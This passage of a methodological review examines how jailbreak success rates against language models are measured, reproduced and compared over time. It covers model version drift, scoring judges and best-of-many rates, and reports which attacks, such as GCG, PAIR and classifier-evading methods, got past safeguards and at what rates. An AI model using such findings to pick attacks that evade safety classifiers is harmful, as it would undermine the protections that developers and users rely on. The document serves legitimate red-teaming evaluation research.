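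The snapshots contain votes but no record of use, so the researchers simulated what people might have sent. They drew ten prompts for each day, and gave each draw an even chance of following one of two rules. Under the rule for novices, the chance of drawing a prompt depends on its net votes v, with negative totals counted as zero:

chance of drawing prompt i = vᵢ / (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ)

The rule for experienced users applies the same formula to how fast a prompt is gaining votes. The result is 3,000 simulated uses of 76 prompts, in which unpopular prompts almost never appear.

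Choosing jailbreak prompts by popularity will usually exaggerate the decline in their success rate, because people voted for prompts that worked on 2023 models, and developers looking for jailbreaks to block could read the same list.

Piet and colleagues also trained a detector on the first month of their data and did not update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. Early prompts became a worse guide to later ones, though the detector still caught most of the later jailbreaks. The simulation may understate the change, because accumulated votes keep popular older prompts in circulation.

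Their second source, a collection called JailbreakHub, shows how many prompts a re-tester's own requirements can exclude. The researchers kept about 900 of the 2,674 distinct prompts labelled as jailbreaks there. They dropped 1,036 elaborate role-plays from one website because each served a single purpose and could not be adapted to a different request. This makes sense for a study of reusable jailbreaks, but it means the study can't show whether the single-purpose ones still work.

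Attacks from papers go through a similar selection when someone re-testing them needs working code or uses a ready-made collection. Angell and colleagues, for instance, took all 33 of their attack strategies from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Jailbreak Foundry can supply missing code only for attacks that have a paper. The direction of the bias is hard to predict. Developers can easily test their models against public code, which would exaggerate the decline, but a collection may also keep the attacks that have lasted best, which would understate it.

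Other attacks never reach a public collection. Zhu, Wang and colleagues had access to some of them because they work at Anthropic. For *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), they collected 28 jailbreaks to measure how much a jailbreak reduces a model's accuracy on difficult biology questions. Of these, 15 came from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which takes reports of jailbreaks from outside testers, and 5 from expert teams at the UK and US government AI safety institutes. Only 7 came from papers, and 1 from a public post.

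The researchers chose the 28 jailbreaks for broad coverage rather than at random, so the figure of 20 out of 28 can't be used to estimate the share of all jailbreaks that are private. Most of the 28 also no longer get past Anthropic's current classifiers, which is unsurprising because people had reported them to the company.

Some jailbreaks still got past the classifier. Zhu and colleagues tested each jailbreak on three Claude models with 25 harmful biology requests and recorded how often the classifier failed to block the exchange. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a published attack that searches automatically for text that misleads the classifier, got through 92% to 100% of the time. A prompt from one of the expert teams got through 84% of the time on two of the models. Some complex encodings, including one from the bug bounty, got through 52% to 92% of the time, but they reduced the models'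 accuracy on the biology questions by about a third. A study limited to papers would have included Boundary Point Jailbreaking but left out the expert team's prompt and the bug-bounty encoding.

Private attacks distort the trend too, but only if their share has changed. If people who published their best jailbreaks in 2023 now sell their best ones to firms such as 0DIN or report them to developers, published attacks will get weaker even if attackers are no less skilled. A retrospective study of public attacks would then find a decline partly caused by the change in where people send their jailbreaks.

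### When the best rate is the right one

An attacker can choose the method that works best, so a defender may reasonably care more about the highest rate than the average. Maple and colleagues consider this the strongest objection to their proposal. They would keep the best rate and publish the other figures beside it.

The objection is sound when an attacker can easily try many configurations and recognise a useful answer, and needs only one. It is weaker if the provider suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests, or if the attacker needs a long series of correct answers. A prompt that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, but a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten. The appropriate measure therefore depends on the attacker's goal. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how the chance of at least one harmful response grows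 with repeated attempts, while Monteuuis and colleagues count only consistent successes.

The success rate of the best single configuration understates the worst case, even for an attacker who needs only one answer. In the 20-variant example, an attacker who tries every variant on the same request succeeds more than 99.99% of the time, if the attempts are independent. The published 53% is far below that rate, though it is also higher than the 40% success rate of any one variant.

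Union Coverage comes closer to this worst case, but it also depends on the number of attempts. Maple and colleagues attribute PAIR's 88% on Mistral to templates that succeed on different requests. If three attempts succeeded independently at the templates' individual rates of 53%, 55% and 69%, they would cover about 93% of requests. Without a test that runs one template three times, it's unclear how much of the coverage comes from using different templates and how much from trying again.

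A worst-case rate is also a poor basis for comparing models over time unless researchers repeat the search on each model. Replaying the bijection configuration that worked best on Mistral would give a success rate of 1% on Llama 3.1, but an attacker who tried all 36 configurations would have succeeded on 43% of the requests.

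## The case that results on hosted models expire when the model changes

Anyone can check a 2023 success rate on Vicuna by downloading the model and running the attack again, but a rate on a hosted model can be checked only while the provider keeps the tested version available. On this view, a success rate on a hosted model describes one company's system at the time of the test. Once the company replaces that system, nobody can confirm the rate, and comparing it with a rate on the current system can't explain why the two differ.

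### What can change behind one name

A provider can change a hosted model without changing the name that programs use to reach it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) mentions changes to the model's weights, its safety policies and the infrastructure that runs it. The table divides these further and adds aliases and system prompts.

| What changes | Possible effect on a jailbreak test | Does a dated snapshot prevent it? |
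|---|---|---|
| Weights | New training changes what the model refuses and how well it follows instructions | Yes, if the provider keeps its promise |
| Version behind an alias | The same name leads to a different model overnight | Yes |
| Input and output filters | A classifier blocks prompts or answers that the model would let through | No |
| System prompt | Hidden instructions make a chat product more or less cautious | No, but API users can usually write their own |
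| Serving software | Faults or changes in routing and sampling alter the responses | No |

Anthropic promises to keep a model's weights constant, but not the software that serves it. Chishti and colleagues cite the company's account of three faults in 2025 that affected Claude Sonnet 4. One misrouted up to 16% of requests, and another put stray characters into responses. A jailbreak test run during those faults could have produced an unusual success rate even though the model's name and API had not changed.

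The layers around a model can greatly affect its behaviour. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. They held 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half through the API and half through the chat product. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouragement of delusions, through the API as in the chat product, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often.

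OpenAI describes the API versions in that test as equivalents of the chat models, so the researchers assumed that both used the same underlying model. If that is right, the difference came from the system prompt or something else around the model. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and went the other way, so no simple correction would turn an API result into a chat result. A jailbreak rate measured through the API may not hold for ChatGPT even on the same day.

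### When nobody can run the original version

The selection gap P − A, the scoring gap A − B and the version gap B − C all depend on A or B, which are rates on the original model. When the provider withdraws that model, researchers can no longer measure either rate.

Saved responses help with scoring but not with the rest. Take the invented attack whose rate fell from 90% to 20%, and suppose its authors kept the model's responses. Re-scoring them with the new judge might turn the published 90% into 63%. That leaves

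63 − 20 = 43 points = luck in the original test + change of model

Luck might account for 8 of those points and the new model for 35, but a split of 20 and 23 would fit the records equally well. Only another run on the original model could show how much of the 63% was repeatable.

A reader can sometimes estimate the most that luck could have added to a result. In the example of the best of 20 variants, luck accounted for about 11 points of a published 90%. The calculation requires the number of variants tried, which a paper may not report.

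The time researchers have to repeat a result varies a lot. OpenAI kept `gpt-4-0314`, a snapshot from March 2023, available until March 2026, which gave them three years. Google's preview versions were available for less time. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of whether models will try to persuade people on harmful topics, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro through Google's cloud service. The available model changed twice while the researchers were designing their test. Google released previews on 25 March and 6 May 2025 and a full version on 17 June, and deprecated earlier versions as new ones came out.

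An old paper can still be useful after its model is withdrawn. If it tested five attacks on the same hosted model in the same week with the same judge, their ranking is still evidence about that model. The absolute success rates are harder to use, because a later study can't check them or reproduce the conditions behind them.

### The break of 16 February 2024

The clearest record of a hosted model changing during a jailbreak study is in Chu, Liu and colleagues' *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), an earlier version of the *JailbreakRadar* paper. They attacked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks, using only methods that need no access to a model's internals. GPT-4 judged whether each response did more than restate the question, gave the information requested and contained relevant content. Its judgments agreed with human labels on 94.8% of 640 responses.

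The GPT-3.5 alias moved from version 0613 to 0125 on 16 February 2024, according to both Chu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues. That day, success rates on GPT-3.5 began to fall for every attack except PAIR. The update largely stopped the hand-written role-play prompts and most of the attacks that disguise a request by encoding, translating or splitting it. Success rates held fairly steady for GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP, which search automatically for a prompt that works.

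GPT-4 served as an unplanned control because its alias pointed to the June 2023 version throughout. Its rates were steadier, with only minor declines for one role-play prompt and one encoding attack. If the judge or the attack code had changed in February, GPT-4's results should have shifted too. The new version of GPT-3.5 is therefore a convincing explanation for the break in that model's results.

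Chu and colleagues also saw small fluctuations after the update and suspected further unannounced changes, but chance could explain many of the fluctuations. Their question set had 160 items. If each test used all of them, with one response per question, the difference between two tests would have a standard error of up to 5.6 percentage points, so a rate could move by 10 points in two weeks even if OpenAI had changed nothing.

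The February results also help explain why Liu and colleagues found no clear gain in version 0125, since they used only the three methods that held steady in the two-weekly test. A study of hand-written prompts would have found a large improvement over the same period. Both results can be right because the update seems to have stopped some kinds of attack but not others.

Without version numbers, results like these can look contradictory. AIM, the role-play prompt that was most popular on JailbreakChat, succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 62% of the time on GPT-4 in Chu and colleagues' main experiment. In Chao and colleagues' tests, also published in 2024, it scored 0% on both. The two studies used different requests and judges, but on Vicuna AIM scored 99% in Chu and colleagues' study and 90% in Chao and colleagues', so the difference in method seems too small to explain the drop from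 99% to 0% on GPT-3.5.

The versions were different, though. Chao and colleagues used `gpt-3.5-turbo-1106` and a January 2024 preview of GPT-4. The 99% figure probably comes from version 0613 of GPT-3.5, since hand-written prompts stopped working well once the alias moved. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched AIM because it was so popular.

OpenAI plans to shut down `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125` and `gpt-4-0613` in October 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat the later part of the two-weekly test on either model.

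### When publishing an attack changes the model

Popularity brought AIM to OpenAI's attention, and publication in a paper can have the same effect. Chao and colleagues tested GCG, an attack that adds a machine-optimised string of characters to a request. They found the strings using Vicuna and then tried them on OpenAI's models, where they worked 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4. After they released the prompts, the success rate on GPT models dropped to about 5%. GPT-4 was already at 4%, so nearly all of the drop must have been on GPT-3.5.

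Chao and colleagues think safety patches were the likely cause. They had shared their prompts and results with leading AI companies before publication, and they suggest using the prompts to train more resistant models. A provider that trained on the prompts or added them to a filter would make those particular prompts fail.

Studying only published attacks can exaggerate the effect of a model change. Suppose ten attacks each work 50% of the time on a model. Researchers publish five, and the provider patches the model so that those five work only 5% of the time, while the other five still work 50% of the time. A retrospective study of the published attacks finds a fall of 45 points. The average fall across all ten is 22.5 points, and someone who uses an unpublished attack sees no fall.

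In the notation of the three gaps, B − C is real for the published attacks, since the new system resists them better. But it isn't a fair estimate of the version gap for attacks in general, because the filter that brought an attack into the study also helped cause the change the study measures. Rerunning the published attacks on the original model would not fix this, because the bias comes from which attacks the study includes.

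Outsiders cannot easily tell how often providers respond to individual papers. A general filter against unnatural text is another plausible explanation for the fall in GCG's success rate. In Chao and colleagues' experiments, a filter that rejects improbable sequences of words cut GCG's success on GPT-3.5 from 47% to 0%, without any training on the prompts. They also released prompts from other attacks and mention no similar fall for those, which is consistent with such a filter.

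The original test used a dated snapshot of GPT-3.5. If the later test used the same snapshot, the weights should have been the same, and a change in the filters around the model is a more likely cause of the different results than new training.

*It's the Thought that Counts* gives another possible example. On topics such as committing physical violence, the full version of Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted to persuade users about 50 percentage points less often than the earlier versions. The paper attributes the drop partly to its own findings. But Google released the safer version in June 2025, the month the paper first appeared, so any influence on the model's training probably came from findings that reached Google before publication. The test also measures a model's willingness to persuade people rather than its resistance to jailbreaks.

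### Telling drift from chance

A rate can change between two tests because the system changed or because language models answer differently each time. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple statistic for comparing consecutive versions of a system:

D = share of requests on which the two versions give different outcomes

In a jailbreak study, the outcome is whether the judge accepts the response. Let a be the share of requests that succeed on the old version and fail on the new one, and b the share that do the reverse. The share of outcomes that change is D = a + b, while the success rate falls by a − b. If a and b are both 20%, the success rate stays the same even though 40% of outcomes change.

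Chen and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on an arithmetic puzzle. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 30.6% to 48.2%, but 77.2% of its final answers changed. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and 67.6% of its final answers changed. A response with a different explanation but the same final answer did not count as changed.

The changes of 67.6% and 77.2% on the puzzle should be compared with how often answers change when the same version is asked twice. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reports that Chen and colleagues also measured this and found disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. The comparison is rough because these rates may come from a different task, but random variation would have to be about ten times as large on the puzzle to produce the changes seen there.

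Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots, so their results show how much a new version can differ from an old one. Chishti and colleagues cite these results as an example of drift without a version change, but the comparison can't establish that a fixed version changed silently. Changes can also be small. Chen and colleagues mention ChatLog, a project that recorded ChatGPT's responses over time and found that the model's performance on common benchmarks mostly moved by less than 5%.

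Jailbreak tests can be much noisier than the arithmetic tests, which used a low randomness setting. If a prompt has a chance p of succeeding on each attempt, two independent attempts on the same model disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That probability is 18% for a prompt that works nine times in ten and 50% for one that works half the time. A study with enough prompts that work half the time could find D = 50% even if the model hadn't changed.

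Subtracting the average same-version disagreement corrects for this. For independent attempts,

D(old, new) − ½ × [D(old, old) + D(new, new)] = average of (p_old − p_new)²

If every prompt works 90% of the time on the old version and 50% on the new one, the two versions will give different outcomes 50% of the time. But running the same prompt twice on one version also gives different outcomes, 18% of the time on the old version and 50% on the new one, for an average of 34%. Subtracting this average from the 50% difference between versions leaves 16%, which is the square of 0.4, the true drop in each prompt's probability of success.

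Kaplan calls comparing a model with itself a null test and likens it to weighing the same object twice. He ran this test on two open-weight models before trying to detect changes he had trained into them. Most of the noise came from the models' own variability rather than from the AI judge, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. He recommends stating how large a change a test could have missed, since a finding of no drift may only mean that the test was too small.

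A null test should compare outcomes rather than wording, because two differently worded refusals are the same outcome in a jailbreak study. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated identical prompts with the randomness setting at zero. The number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for the hosted GPT-4o mini and 9% for a small Llama model run locally. The comparison between the models is weak because the paper describes the Llama model inconsistently.

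The old version's outcomes must also come from a fresh run. If researchers save only prompts that succeeded once, some will fail on a second run of the same model. All the changes will be from success to failure, so the model will look safer even though it hasn't changed. To avoid this error, researchers have to run the saved prompts at least twice more on the old version, which they can't do once the provider has withdrawn it.

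### Two changes under an unchanged name

Kirgis and colleagues report a large shift in behaviour under a single API name, `gpt-5-chat-latest`. They compared their own October 2025 results with August results from SpiralBench, the benchmark they had based their test on. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in the conversations had reversed in those two months.

The name is an alias, so OpenAI could have caused the reversal by pointing it at a newer version. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in the test, and a change in how that model ran could also have affected the conversations. The result is about delusions, not jailbreaks, but it shows that an alias and a year are not enough to identify what a study tested.

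A similar reversal under a dated snapshot would be more troubling, because researchers use snapshots to avoid this problem. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) claims to have found one. This Liu, who did not lead *Robustness Over Time*, studied an agent that chooses among 11 ways of prompting a model and gives more weight to those a judge prefers. The experiment measured how far preferences learned on one kind of task carried over to another. A score of zero means no carry-over, and Liu counts anything above 0.5 as strong.

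Liu ran the same procedure in May and June 2026, using the snapshot name `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` for the judge both times. The eight May runs had an average score of 1.18 in one direction, with every run above 0.7, while the eight June runs all scored exactly zero. Liu concludes that a silent update to the model is the only plausible explanation.

Eight runs a month is a small sample, but such a clean split is very unlikely to be chance. A technical fault is more plausible. To score exactly zero, the agent must end up with identical weights whether or not it first trained on the other kind of task. Normally the weights would differ, because the agent picks its methods at random and adjusts the weights after every round. But zeros could easily occur eight times in a row if the weights never changed, for example because the program couldn't read the judge's verdicts. Two other judges in the paper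 also gave scores of exactly zero in most runs, which could point to a problem with the procedure.

Liu had accessed GPT-4o through a third-party service, not directly through OpenAI. On 27 June, a rerun of the same snapshot through a different service again gave scores of about 1. Liu takes this to confirm that the carry-over is real. But the result also weakens the case for a silent update, because a lasting change at OpenAI should have affected both services. Running the snapshot through both on the same day would have helped distinguish a change in the model from a fault in the first service.

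## Whether published success rates can be reproduced under the original conditions

Repeating the original test on the original model can show how much luck or selection inflated a published success rate. If the repeat produces a similar rate, selection explains little of any later drop, which is more likely due to a change in the scoring or the model.

### Thirty attacks rebuilt from their papers

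The main evidence comes from *Jailbreak Foundry*, whose software uses language models to turn an attack paper into working code. One model reads the paper and writes a plan, a second writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan. If the original authors released their code, the models use it to fill in details missing from the paper.

The researchers rebuilt 30 attacks, 22 with the help of released code and eight from the papers' text alone. They took one setting from each paper's main results, usually the one with the most recent GPT model. They matched the requests, target model, attack settings and judge as closely as they could, and kept each paper's definition of success.

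On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published rates. The differences ranged from −16 to +20 points, with a mean absolute difference of 5.7. PAIR, for example, scored 64% against a published 62%, and TAP scored 86% against 94%. Three of the listed differences don't match the rates beside them, but recalculating from the rates gives the same average and a mean absolute difference of 5.9.

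Chance could explain much of this scatter. The published rates average 84%. If two teams each test an attack with a true rate of 84% on their own sample of 50 requests, their results will differ by about 6 points on average. Teams that use the same requests should agree more closely.

The average difference is more relevant to selection. Its standard error is 1.5 points if the 30 differences are independent. In the earlier example of the winner's curse, where a team publishes the best of 20 variants, a published 90% should fall by about 11 points on a re-run. The average here shows no drop close to that size.

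The averages for smaller groups, calculated from the paper's rates, are less even.

| Attacks | Number | Mean difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Published rate above 90% | 15 | −3.2 |
| Published rate below 90% | 15 | +3.7 |
| Rebuilt with released code | 22 | +2.0 |
| Rebuilt from text alone | 8 | −4.5 |

The first two rows fit what repeating noisy measurements would produce, since a very high first result is more likely to include good luck. Rates near 100% also have little room to rise. The last two rows suggest that missing details weaken a rebuilt attack, but attacks with released code may also differ in other ways.

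### Repairs in one direction

When a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 percentage points short of its published success rate, the researchers had a language model compare the new code with the plan and any released code, list likely causes of the shortfall and patch them. They kept the patched version only if it scored at least as well as the first. Six attacks went through this process, and their average shortfall fell from 16.2 points to 7.6.

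Attacks that scored above their published rates got no such check, even though four exceeded them by more than 10 points. Without the repairs, the overall average would be about −1.5 points, or −1.8 using the final rates listed for the six attacks, which don't quite match the stated 7.6.

When a reproduction gets a lower success rate than the published one, it makes sense to look for mistakes, because a programming error usually weakens an attack. But the reproduced rate would also be lower if the published rate was too high, so a team that keeps debugging until the two rates match will tend to confirm the published rate.

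One of the six attacks, which rewords a request so that its intent seems harmless, still scored 56% after the repair, compared with a published 72%. The researchers found that its core logic already matched the released code. They suspect that differences in message formatting and length limits caused the gap, though an inflated published rate would produce the same result.

The largest gain was for an attack that hides key words of the request behind a simpler task. Its success rate rose from 68% to 88%, which the researchers attribute partly to stronger retries in their version. If so, they tested a more effective attack than the original. Gains like this can raise the average enough to hide inflated rates for other attacks.

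The result can also depend on which models write and check the code. ReNeLLM scored 72.4% in the main experiment, against a published 58.9%. When the researchers replaced or removed one of the three models in their system, the five resulting rates were between 54% and 66% and averaged 59.6%, within a point of the published figure. The 13.5-point gain may therefore be due more to how the attack was rebuilt than to anything in the original paper.

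### Details that papers leave out

The researchers rebuilt five attacks with and without the released code to see how much it helped. The average success rate was 66.5% using only the papers' text and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. The code added about 5 percentage points for two of the attacks and 49 for an elaborate multi-turn one.

The researchers chose these five partly because they showed the largest gains in the main experiment, so the averages don't represent all 30. Still, someone working only from the papers would have concluded that the published rates were about 10 points too high, even though the missing details were enough to explain the shortfall. A failed reproduction from the text alone is therefore weak evidence that the original result was wrong.

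Small setup choices can change the success rate even when researchers have the original model's weights. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran GCG, an attack that appends a machine-optimised string, on Llama 3.1 8B under slightly different settings. With Meta's recommended conversation format, the attack succeeded on 77% of requests. The rate was 85% with a widely used alternative format, 71% with the weights stored at lower precision, and 47% without the system message.

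A researcher could reasonably choose any of these settings and might not report which one they used. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 requests are compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 58%, and many jailbreak studies use fewer requests than that.

Released code can also carry errors into a re-run. Beyer and colleagues found that two widely used implementations often failed to exclude the special tokens that mark the structure of a conversation, so the resulting attacks may be impossible for a user to type into a chat window. Anyone who follows such code will probably reproduce both the published rate and the mistake.

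### How close the conditions were

All 30 target models in *Jailbreak Foundry* were hosted, 29 by OpenAI and one by Anthropic. The paper names them without snapshot dates, and the checking model is instructed to verify only the target model's name. The re-runs may therefore have used different versions from the original tests.

A change in model version could greatly affect the result of a re-run. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's refusal rate under GPTFuzz rose from 21.9% to 55.0% across three snapshots. If an alias had moved to a more resistant version before a re-run, the success rate should have dropped even if the published figure was accurate. Published and re-run rates agree closely on average, which suggests that this didn't happen often, or that the rebuilt attacks were stronger than the originals and offset the drop.

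Timing probably helped, because 18 of the 30 attacks come from papers dated 2025 and many of the re-runs may have taken place within a year of publication. Only four come from 2023, the year many of the old jailbreaks in retrospective studies date from, so the result is better evidence about recent papers than about early ones.

The researchers' choice of papers also limits the result. They included only papers with results on JailbreakBench or AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests. A standard set of requests makes a test easier to repeat, so papers that used private or unusual requests might reproduce less well. *Jailbreak Foundry*'s conference slides cite a collection of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024, which roughly indicates how many remain untested. If the researchers also dropped attacks they couldn't rebuild, the average would be too favourable.

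For three attacks, the original paper had used human judges and the researchers substituted GPT-4o. Their re-run success rates differed from the published rates by −6.0, +2.0 and −4.2 points. The differences are modest, but changing the judge meant the re-runs did not fully preserve the original scoring.

A matching success rate doesn't prove that a rebuilt attack works the same way as the original. The researchers inspected four attacks in detail and found no change to their basic mechanisms. They also used three requests to compare the original and rebuilt versions of a fifth attack, which rephrases requests in the past tense. Both versions succeeded on the same two requests and failed on the third. The slides describe these as targeted checks, not proof that all 30 rebuilt attacks work like the originals.

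### Lower scores under a stricter definition

In *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested 37 jailbreak methods on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. They used StrongREJECT, a benchmark they introduced with 313 harmful requests and its own judge. The scores were usually well below those in the papers that introduced the methods.

Souly and colleagues give the example of an attack that translates requests into Scots Gaelic, which had a published success rate of 43% on GPT-4. The original paper illustrated it with a shortened response that seemed to contain dangerous instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, they found that most of the full responses were empty or incoherent.

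StrongREJECT's judge first decides whether the model refused. It then rates how specific and how convincing the response is, with each rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The score measures how useful the responses are on average, so it isn't directly comparable with a success rate. If a model gives a half-useful answer to every request, its StrongREJECT score is 0.5, while a judge that checks only for refusals gives a success rate of 100%.

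On GPT-4o, only two of the methods scored above 0.5. But an attacker who could pick the best method for each request would have scored 0.95, so the low scores for individual methods do not mean the model was safe.

Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses on a scale from 1 to 5 to check their judge and several others. They rescaled the ratings from 0 to 1 and took the median for each response. The table shows how far above or below these ratings some of the automated judges scored on average.

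| Judge | Average error |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 |
| Language model asked whether the target refused | +0.35 |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness on a scale | +0.21 |
| The judge from the PAIR paper | +0.15 |
| Classifier from HarmBench | +0.01 |
| StrongREJECT, scored by a language model | +0.01 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 |

Phrase matching also ranked the attacks badly. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking correlated at −0.39 with the human ranking, so people tended to give lower rankings to attacks that scored well on phrase matching.

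These errors depend partly on the sample. A judge that counts harmless responses as successes will look worse when most responses are harmless, and few of the jailbreaks in this test worked on the three models with safety training. The comparison also favours judges that share the benchmark's definition of success, which is usefulness to an attacker. The PAIR judge scores how far a response breaks ethical, legal or safety guidelines, so some of its apparent error comes from using a different definition.

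Souly and colleagues found that scores were also low because jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. They applied the 37 methods to Dolphin, an open-weight model retrained to remove its safety training. Since Dolphin answers harmful requests anyway, a lower score should reflect worse answers, not more refusals. The methods that did most to stop other models refusing tended to reduce Dolphin's scores the most.

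A second experiment used 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The researchers rewrote the questions with each jailbreak method and gave them to GPT-4o. Again, the methods that best overcame refusals tended to lower the model's accuracy.

A judge that checks only for refusals does not measure this loss of quality, so it gives its highest scores to some of the attacks that damage the answers most. The title of Zhu and colleagues' paper suggests that newer models may lose less quality, but some complex encodings still reduced accuracy considerably in their tests.

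### How both results can be true

*Jailbreak Foundry* measured a different gap from Souly and colleagues. It kept each paper's scoring, so the difference between its rates and the published ones estimates the selection gap, P − A, as long as the model and the attack were the same. Souly and colleagues changed the scoring, the requests and often the target model, so their lower scores can also include the scoring gap and the version gap.

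A published success rate can be reproducible without measuring how often an attack produces harmful help. Suppose an old model gives vague but polite answers to 90% of harmful requests under some attack. A paper that counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a success reports 90%, and repeating the test with the same rule also gives about 90%. Counting only the answers that would help an attacker gives a rate close to zero.

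Nguyen and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, with 50 requests for each model, and scored the results in three ways: phrase matching, a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of responses, and a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions, with scores above 0.5 counted as successes. The table gives averages over the three target models.

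| Attack | Phrase matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Nested fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (evolutionary search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
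| Examples of harmful answers | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The average success rate over the eight attacks is 68.3% with phrase matching and 26.8% with the Qwen3 judge. This gap of about 41 percentage points is roughly seven times the mean absolute difference between published and reproduced rates in *Jailbreak Foundry*. Translation has the highest success rate under phrase matching, but under the Qwen3 judge it succeeds less often than sending the request unchanged.

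No single correction would convert one column into another. The classifier counts none of the fictional scenarios as successes, while the Qwen3 judge counts more than a third. The Qwen3 judge isn't always stricter than phrase matching. With the persuasion attack on Vicuna, it counted a success on every request, while phrase matching counted 92%. Phrase matching can miss a success because a response can include a refusal phrase and still give the harmful answer.

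Nguyen and colleagues didn't systematically test the Qwen3 judge against human labels or repeat the full experiment. Qwen3 also helped write the persuasion prompts and guide PAIR, which could favour those attacks. One informal check was fairly reassuring. When they sent Llama 2 each plain request 100 times, it gave a harmful answer to about 42% of the requests according to a manual reading, and 50% according to the judge.

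Phrase matching is an extreme case, and none of the 30 settings in *Jailbreak Foundry* used it. Most used GPT-4 or GPT-4o as the judge. A stricter judge might therefore lower those rates by much less than 41 points, although the errors GPT-4 judges made in Souly and colleagues' test suggest that the change could still be substantial.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together allow a meaningful comparison of two success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that both rates measure the same thing. In their analogy to a medical trial, if 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for two years and 40% on the old one survive for three, the figures do not show that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part.

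The second condition, measurement validity, requires each rate to measure accurately what it is supposed to measure. This depends on both a sensible definition of success and an accurate judge. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a study could define an unsafe response as one containing the word "hibiscus". This definition would be precise and easy to apply, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

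The translation attack fails the second condition under phrase matching, which counts an answer that merely translates the request as a success. Comparing one attempt with the best of many fails the first condition, because the single-attempt rate measures how often an attack works, while the best-of-many rate measures how many requests it succeeds on at least once.

Suppose a paper allows 20 attempts at each request and reports the share of requests with at least one success. A later study uses the same model and judge but makes only one attempt per request, and 5% of the attempts succeed. That result is consistent with a range of published rates, depending on how the successes are spread across the requests.

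| Chance of success on each attempt | One attempt | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for every request | 5% | 64% |
| 50% for a tenth of requests, 0% for the rest | 5% | 10% |
| 100% for a twentieth of requests, 0% for the rest | 5% | 5% |

In the first case, the success rate appears to fall by 59 points although neither the model nor the attack has changed. In the last case, it doesn't fall at all. Someone who knows only the 5% rate can't tell which case applies, so no general formula can convert one kind of rate into the other.

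Sampling settings can change how much the chance of success varies between requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues increased the randomness of a model's responses to 100 harmful requests, the average success rate for one attempt stayed mostly flat until the highest settings, but the chances for individual requests varied much more. Two studies could therefore agree on the rate for one attempt and still get different rates for the best of many attempts.

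The success rate can also depend on which attempts are judged. Two studies could both describe their result as the best of 20 but score it differently. One might show the final judge every response and count a success if it accepts any of them, while the other might have a separate model pick the most promising response and pass only that one to the judge. With the same responses and the same judge, the first method can never give a lower rate than the second.

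Changing the number of attempts may also change the attack itself. When Nguyen and colleagues cut the rewriting attack to a single search, they also left it with only one starting point, which may have changed which prompts it tried. It is therefore unclear how much of the reversal in the attack's ranking against the fictional scenario came from the number of responses.

Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if an attack never works, and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses with independent mistakes, it will record at least one false success on 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts each. A re-test with one attempt per request would give about 1%, so the success rate would appear to have fallen by more than 38 percentage points.

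## Whether later models have lost the weakness or only block known prompts

An attack can stop working on a later model either because the model no longer complies with that kind of prompt or because the provider recognises and blocks that particular prompt. In the second case, a reworded version could still work, so the drop in the original prompt's success rate is a poor guide to how safe the model is.

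Suppose 1,000 wordings of a role-play get past an old model, and 50 of them are online. If the provider blocks only those 50, a study that replays them will find a success rate of 0%, even though the other 950 still work. An adaptive attack would probably find a working one about as easily as before.

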